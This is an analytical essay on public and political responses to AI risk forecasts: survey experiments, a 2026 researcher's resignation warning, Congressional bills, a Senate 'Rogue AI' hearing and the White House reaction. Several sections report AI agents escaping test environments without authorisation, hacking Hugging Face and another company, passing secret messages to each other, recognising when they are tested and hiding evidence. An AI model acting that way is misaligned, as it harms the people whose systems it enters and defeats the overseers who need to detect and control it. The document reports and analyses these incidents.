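Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment on a related question. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and publicly registered their plan in advance. They published in March 2026 but collected the answers in October and November 2024, so their results also predate most of the forecasts that attracted wide attention.

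The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and in the balanced one, called the future uncertain and described both possibilities. In all three, the politician also promised policies to match. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably read it more carefully than most people read the news.

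In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
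| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Unlike the dates in Menon and Zhang's texts, the message in these statements clearly affected what people wanted. But the pessimistic statement's effect of 6.7 points was only about 0.14 standard deviations, and Menon and Zhang would have missed an effect of that size between two of their groups almost a third of the time. The difference in sample size may therefore partly explain why the experiments' results differ.

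The three statements differed less in their effects on support for specific policies. All of them slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Even the optimistic statement did so, which suggests that some people respond to the subject itself, whatever the prediction. One exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported significantly more than readers of the optimistic one. People who become more worried about AI do not automatically favour every measure against it. In both experiments, general concern was easier to change than support for a basic income or retraining.

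None of the statements made people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced ones made them less willing to sign a petition, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Signing one on Change.org was free and took a minute, but only about 3% of all respondents did so, compared with the 43% who had said they would.

The effects may also have been brief. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. But this smaller survey would usually have detected only differences of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed the original effect even if it had fully lasted. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also took place between the two surveys.

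Another experiment suggests that people respond more when they can picture AI doing their own work. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, though not for ordinary redistribution. They gave no date, but they made the threat concrete, as a near date should under construal level theory.

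### Whether a story does more than a number

Menon and Zhang's respondents read a prediction with a year in it. Most people who heard about *AI 2027* or Citrini's memo heard a story, and a story might make an event feel close whatever its date.

The best evidence that stories can do this comes from outside AI policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a system that helps people write about their own lives after an imagined event. Participants describe their job, family and routine, the system writes an opening based on those details, and they continue the story with the system for about six minutes. One experiment, on science funding, included 1,007 Americans. The treatment group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other experiment, which included 894 people, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Control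 groups read a professionally written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

In both experiments, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading someone else's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was much less consistent. Compared with reading a story, writing one raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16, with almost no effect among people who already knew something about science funding.

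Feeling that an event is close seems to influence people's policy views most when they have not yet formed a firm opinion. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference in results. If familiarity is the reason, though, forecasts about AI and jobs will have less effect each year as people hear more of them, but forecasts of an unfamiliar danger, such as AI systems escaping their developers' control, might still change minds.

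A live event at Harvard fits the same pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI if companies develop it unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The study had no control group, and an audience with a starting median of 50% is far from typical. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

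Researchers have directly compared stories about AI with statistics, but for present-day harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read either one victim's story or statistics about the scale of a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every version increased concern, but the victims' stories increased it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling version described someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent.

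This is awkward for anyone warning about superintelligence, which has no victims yet. A scenario can invent victims, but *AI 2027* mostly follows a company and two governments and shows little of what happens to ordinary people. The product manager in Citrini's scenario who ends up driving for Uber is closer to the kind of victim that worked in the experiment.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to read *AI 2027*, or a similar scenario, and others to read the same forecast in plain numbers. In one of the few that came close, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 AI experts one of four texts, including an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* and a news article that did not mention AGI. He asked them before and after reading whether they agreed with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".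 At the start, 42% agreed with that one. With about 28 readers per text, a simple comparison between two texts would reliably detect only a large difference, of around three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an even smaller test, with 42 members of an online group for people interested in AI risk. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough, much as in the plot of *AI 2027*. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, which would reassure critics who fear that stories about an AI race encourage one. However, the sample was too small and too familiar with the subject to settle the question.

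*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a packet of "Doomsday" articles, mainly to check whether one reading session can change opinions at all. Neuroscience News describes three experiments with 10,800 people on whether stories of extinction distract attention from the harms AI already causes. None of these larger experiments compared a story with a table of probabilities, or an early date with a late one.

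Researchers could settle the question by giving each person either a scenario or a short numerical summary, with either an early or a late date, and then asking whether they believed the date and which policies they wanted. They would need about 6,300 people in four equal groups to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups. Testing whether an early date matters more in a scenario than in a summary would require about twice as many people, because it involves comparing two differences, each with its own error. Battiston and colleagues' sample was almost that large.

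## Jacob Coxon's warning and the response of Congress in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Senior colleagues agreed with him in public, and within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but by early December none of their main proposals had become law. Most of these proposals predated the warning, and members also had another reason for alarm after AI agents hacked real companies over the summer.

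### The summer before the warning

In April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, brought together Chinese and American computer scientists to discuss whether AI could wipe out humanity. He complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

In July OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, PBS reported. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had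 got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies the same month and called for a nationwide pause. His letter cited the Hugging Face attack and a more recent case in which a Meta model had hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*.

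On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Coxon published his warning five days later.

### What Coxon and his colleagues claimed

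Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprints two of the replies that made the post much bigger news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel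 Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about what AI developers believe, but gave a different timeframe. Coxon's date, the end of the decade, was little more than three years away, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years. If the risk were equal in every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 3% chance before the end of 2029. That is not Hubinger's own estimate, because he said *more* than 10% and may think the risk comes early. Coxon gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with 1% as well as 50%. He also told CBS News (2026) that AI is safe for people to use today and that the danger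 lies in more powerful systems.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board on 9 September. He wrote that if companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. He did not say when this might happen.

### Why this warning spread

AI researchers had resigned over safety before, but their warnings reached far fewer people than Coxon's. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's drew about 25 times as many. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", which at most about a million people saw in its first two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*,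 counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related resignation or collective statement from the leading labs since 2023.

Coxon's wording probably helped. Leike complained about a company's culture, which matters mainly to people who follow the company. Coxon said in one sentence who might die and when, and that the people responsible believed it, and readers needed no technical knowledge to repeat it.

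His resignation also cost him money. He left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, and told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value. The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right.

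The replies from Coxon's colleagues may have mattered even more. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or badly informed, especially one who stayed only four months. It was much harder to dismiss Hubinger, who said the same thing while still leading the company's alignment science team. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains why his number shocked people outside the field. AI researchers may use "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but a passenger told by Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would take the number literally.

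Lichtenberg puts more weight on the audience. Opposition to data centres had grown sharply since the spring, so many Americans already disliked the AI industry when the post appeared. He also suggests an "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start because an early post happened to reach the right accounts. The number of views therefore cannot show whether Coxon's argument was better than Sharma's.

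### The dispute over the claim

Critics of the post were answering two different claims. Coxon's literal claim was about what AI developers believe, and his colleagues' replies are decent evidence for it. The other claim was that those developers are right, and neither the post nor the replies offered much evidence on that. Even Axios, which urged its readers to take the warnings seriously, admitted that they were "impossible to validate or appraise".

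Critics again dismissed the warnings as hype, and suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulation that would favour established companies. Axios replied that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who had seen unreleased models and were increasingly frightened. This is better evidence that the insiders are sincere than that they are right. They can see from unreleased models how quickly AI is improving, but the chance of extinction also depends on things they know less about, such as how governments would respond to an emergency. People who already fear AI are more likely to join an alignment team, or a company known for caution, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it looks.

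The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled by Hubinger's reply. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. It did not arrive on that schedule, which is a reason to discount certainty about a date. But Hubinger had not claimed such certainty, and his estimate leaves up to a 90% chance that people survive the decade. Newport's title suggests a different complaint, about the staff's conduct. If they really believe that their work might kill billions, saying so does not excuse them for continuing.

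A reporter at Fortune (2026) objected that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The objection is fair for ordinary readers, whom Shumer had at least told to start using AI. For governments, Coxon did suggest that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

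Coxon was also less of a whistleblower than Axios' headline implied. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pressing ahead. His accusation that the company was not acting responsibly was therefore a judgement about its taking part in the race, and included no specific breach for Congress to investigate.

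### What members of Congress said

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier statements by AI companies' staff, and included lawmakers who are seldom forceful in debates about AI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell".

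Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, records a wide range of proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could shut it down. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI and the country's future.

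Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research at the 2025 hearing on China, was more cautious. He wrote that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI but that "we need AI to flourish", and he asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". He was already the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's bill, so he did not oppose all regulation.

House leaders did much less. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create the select committee if his party won. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said AI should be a top priority for the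 next Congress.

Some Democrats were unconvinced. The top Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same member still supported a select committee, because its staff could learn about AI so that everyone else would not have to. Support for such proposals is therefore unreliable evidence that a member believed the forecast.

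### Old bills and a new audience

A week after Coxon's post, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. The table shows how far the main proposals had progressed before the post.

| Proposal | Backers | Before 8 September | Later in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch in AI systems | Lieu, Moran | Existing bill | Lieu promoted it |
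| Federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Existing bill | They asked leaders for a vote |
| Frontier Act, a broad AI law | Representatives Trahan and Obernolte | Existing proposal | They promoted it |
| Law on catastrophic risks | Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | In preparation by July | Cruz discussed it on television |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Announced on 3 September | Unveiled on 23 September |
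| Select committee on AI | Gallego, Lieu | Unclear | Democratic leaders undecided |
| Special session on AI | Luna | Apparently new | House leaders signalled no action before the election |

Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that its sponsors might introduce it as early as the following week, so they could not have prepared it in only two days.

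Roughly as Kingdon's theory would predict, members who already had a solution used the sudden attention to promote it, and the proposals that seem most influenced by the warning were the least developed. Some of the activity had little to do with extinction. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus that week to give small AI businesses a say in policy, with a federal framework for AI as one of its goals.

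Members of Congress answered Coxon's warning about loss of control, which was also the subject of *AI 2027*, about as quickly as officials had answered Citrini's memo about layoffs. This also complicates the contrast between how officials respond to the two subjects, since a warning about loss of control can get a fast response if enough people see it at once.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

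Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks; Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that the list included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. News of the briefing came out the day after Coxon's post, but Sanders had probably begun arranging it earlier, and the briefing's stated purpose was to discuss the recent incident and AI's dangers more generally.

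He and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

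*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most forecasters call a system that only matches people AGI. The bill's summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and by the lower standard some existing models might already qualify. The magazine Reason made a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

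A broad definition allows a ban to apply before AI is unmistakably superintelligent. Waiting until then may be too late if, as Ord's comparison with walking into a cloud suggests, nobody can tell at which step AI becomes superintelligent. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". This criterion describes the danger more directly, but it would be very hard to test for safely.

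The bill's provisions do not depend on Coxon's date. A permanent ban makes sense to anyone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build in any decade, though the immediate pause is easier to justify if the danger is near. Sanders defended both as a precaution. In December he conceded that experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His reasoning is similar to that of the mayor beside the volcano in Ord's example.

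Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, a much gloomier view than Hubinger's. Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak, but more than a thousand of their colleagues had already signed the letter in July. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass, because the Republicans who controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

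### Kokotajlo's testimony

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on what he called "Rogue AI". The hearing's full title, given on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page, refers to "AI Agent Attacks". The Hugging Face incident dominated the discussion. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear.

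One of the witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both were trying to automate the rest of AI research. He could not say when they would succeed, but guessed "about 50% chance by end of 2028". *AI 2027*, by contrast, had given a median and acknowledged uncertainty only in a footnote and its supporting material.

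Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, used the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the forecast, without mentioning Coxon. About a thousand agents had taken part, and he expected a company with fully automated research to run groups hundreds of times larger. The agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and carried it out anyway, although they had apparently received alignment training and had reasonable scores on safety tests. He feared that people might not notice similar behaviour in a year or two, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

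Kokotajlo had no recommendations ready when Vance read his scenario, but this time he made two. The first was much greater transparency. He said that METR's investigators had looked into only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out.

His second recommendation was to move computing power away from AI research. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research. He suggested around 10%, which would cut research computing to a fifth of its current level. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, research computing would return to its old level in about a year and a half, so the company would gain time but would still have to use it well. The measure would also require someone outside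 the company to check how it uses its chips, so it depends on the first recommendation.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley preferred to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents and planned a bill to do so, which put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Liability suits a case like Hugging Face, where a victim can sue, but it offers little protection against the disaster Coxon described, because nobody would be left to sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing laws might already help hold companies responsible. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident, a case OpenAI called "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained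 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

### What the warning caused and what the incidents caused

The agents' attacks are a strong rival explanation for most of what Congress did. Sanders based his August letter and his announcement of 3 September on them. In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to computer networks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed the growing interest in AI on Capitol Hill to autonomous cyberattacks, while WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) presented Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face hack together. The Hugging Face attack also fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event much better than a forecast does, and people could believe it had happened without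 trusting a forecaster.

More details of the attacks emerged in the week of the post, when six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements out of concern that AI could speed up its own development.

But the incidents alone do not explain the timing. Sharma's warning came before them and caused no comparable stir in Congress. Neither did the July letter, although it followed an escape by OpenAI's models and had more than 1,100 signatories, some of them far better known than Coxon. Members rushed to respond within hours of Coxon's post, a blunt sentence that gave a date and was seen by an enormous number of people. Three cases are too few to isolate a cause, and Altman had also made alarming remarks days before the post. Most plausibly, the incidents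 made members receptive, and Coxon's post determined when they spoke and how many did. The post might have had the same reception as Sharma's warning if the incidents had not happened. Without the post, Sanders and Hawley would probably have gone ahead, but Luna would have had less reason to ask for a special session that week.

The election gave candidates a reason to talk about a subject that worried voters, particularly where people were angry about data centres. But the House also left for six weeks to campaign just as attention peaked, and Democrats who expected to win had a reason to save the issue for 2027, when they could write the law themselves.

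### How far it got by December

No other forecast since 2024 had attracted so much notice so quickly. Coxon's post had almost twice as many views as Shumer's essay, according to X's own figures. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, repeats a claim that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million *people*, but a count of views doesn't measure this because one person can view a post several times.

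The best evidence that people believe the forecasts comes from the labs, where Coxon gave up shares and others signed statements that could damage their employer or their careers. The evidence from Congress is weaker, because a politician risks very little by calling for action two months before an election, and most members said rules were needed without saying whether they expected a catastrophe by 2030. Cruz sounded frightened, while the anonymous Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

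The warning did not lead to any change in the law. In a Senate floor speech on 1 December, Sanders was still asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he complained that Congress was letting companies develop and deploy AI "without even the most basic safeguards". Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that kill-switch bills had been introduced, but not that any had passed. She also quotes Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade, which he had written nearly three months earlier.

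OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, not to anything Coxon wrote. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

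## The White House response, from "hoax" to a voluntary accord

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's warning, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Fifteen days later he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies made voluntary promises to control and audit their AI systems. The most specific promises concern AI breaking into other people's computers, which it had already done. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines.

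### From the "doom loop" to the "Hoax Buster"

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, answered Coxon on 10 September at a defence industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the end of humanity, and that people's fears of data centres and change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he thought the free market, industry cooperation and work with the government could limit the harm. Michael had helped lead talks with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, over the company's demand for extra safeguards on military uses of its models. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

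A company loses business when its product harms its customers, but it has less commercial reason to protect bystanders unless a court or regulator makes it pay for harming them. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar for the first year of the administration, accused the people raising the alarm of acting together. He has since left the White House but co-chairs the president's science council, and Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes him as a powerful adviser with direct access to Trump. Around 11 September, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an organised campaign, suggesting it was a "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and with competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).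 By 16 September, Sacks had suggested that Coxon's resignation was also "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

During a visit to Ireland on 13 September, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he published six posts on the subject. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him comparing the fear of AI to "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his links to Russia. He accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Speaker Johnson backed him.

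On 21 September Trump again called the danger a hoax but made a small concession. A week earlier he had allowed for no safeguard except himself. Now he wrote, "We will be careful," and added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

### The record of failed forecasts

In the same post, reprinted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), Trump argued, without naming anyone, that the people who now say AI will kill everyone once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" from global warming. Coxon and the colleagues who supported him are AI researchers, and none is known for climate forecasts.

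Trump also misstated the old climate forecast. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Headlines and some politicians described this as having twelve years to save the world. The panel had not predicted that everyone would die, and the twelve years do not end until 2030.

He could have made a better case by citing earlier AI forecasts that missed, which are a reason to doubt Coxon's date. Herbert Simon's predicted dates were decades too early, and the revision of *AI 2027* had already angered Sriram Krishnan when Krishnan was the White House's senior AI adviser.

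Failed forecasts count for much less against the danger itself. Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so the record would contain only failures whether the danger was large or small. A fairer check is how well forecasters predict smaller dangers along the way. Scott Alexander, for example, correctly expected hacking to be the first one to frighten people.

Amodei made another such prediction on 12 September, in an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he worried a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. That means between March and September 2027. His forecast is about what agents will be able to do, so it could be right even if no takeover happens.

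### Who would gain from regulation

Sacks presented the panic as a ploy by the industry's major players. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that most regulation works this way. If every developer of advanced AI had to spend $50 million a year on licences and tests, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would lose half. Developers who give their models away might be unable to pay at all, which may be why the All-In hosts connected the alarm with open-source AI.

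Trump's posts contradict this argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies would have no reason to frighten people into supporting rules that would ruin them. Sacks could reply that executives expect mild rules and may get harsh ones, but then his argument depends on which rules they request. Expensive licences would favour the leading companies. A permanent ban on superintelligence, as in the bill by Sanders and Casar, would rule out the product that many of their investors hope for. A temporary slowdown would delay the leading companies' growth but might also preserve their lead.

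Share prices provide some evidence. They slipped on the first trading day after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for restraint, because investors evidently expected slower development to reduce demand for chips and data centres, costing the wider industry money. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies Sacks's argument concerns most, had listed its shares yet, so the fall does not show how investors expected a slowdown to affect them.

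Asked about his motive, Coxon said he had given up his Anthropic shares. That supports his own sincerity but doesn't rule out a financial motive at his former employer, which could benefit from a warning it had nothing to do with. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they would sell more. Researchers can likewise be sincere while the companies that employ them hope to profit.

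The evidence that someone orchestrated the warning is thin. The conservative site RedState cited reporting that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help (Smith, 2026, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*). If the reporting is right, it casts doubt on Coxon's candour and helps explain how the post spread so far. It would not explain why Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers agreed with him under their own names, or why more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a letter about pacing AI in July.

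Opponents of regulation have interests too. In mid-September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump officials had privately researched whether Sacks could profit from blocking AI rules, according to Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, though this does not show that he could. Sacks has also endorsed an election campaign operation, worth more than $100 million, that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, which is hard to reconcile with a company leader pursuing strict regulation. Because there is so much money on both sides, people's motives cannot settle whether the danger is real.

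### The lead over China

Trump's third argument was that restraint would help China. He wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and, a week later, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He also claimed that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

The longer a slowdown lasts, the more of its lead the United States would lose. Vance has put that lead at 12 months, perhaps two years. If it is 12 months and American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead would shrink to six months. A complete pause of two months would shorten it by two months. If Chinese developers rely partly on copied or stolen American advances, as Leopold Aschenbrenner feared, they would slow down as well and the lead would shrink less.

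Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only a few months could decide a war, so someone who expects superintelligence soon might still refuse to give it up. The China argument is therefore strongest for people who accept much of the forecast that Trump was rejecting. Trump accepted part of it, predicting that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he denied that anyone could lose control of something so powerful. The size of the American lead has no bearing on whether that could happen.

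Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. Such coordination would meet Trump's objection to slowing down alone if China agreed and each country could check what the other was doing.

### Chinese and European officials in the same weeks

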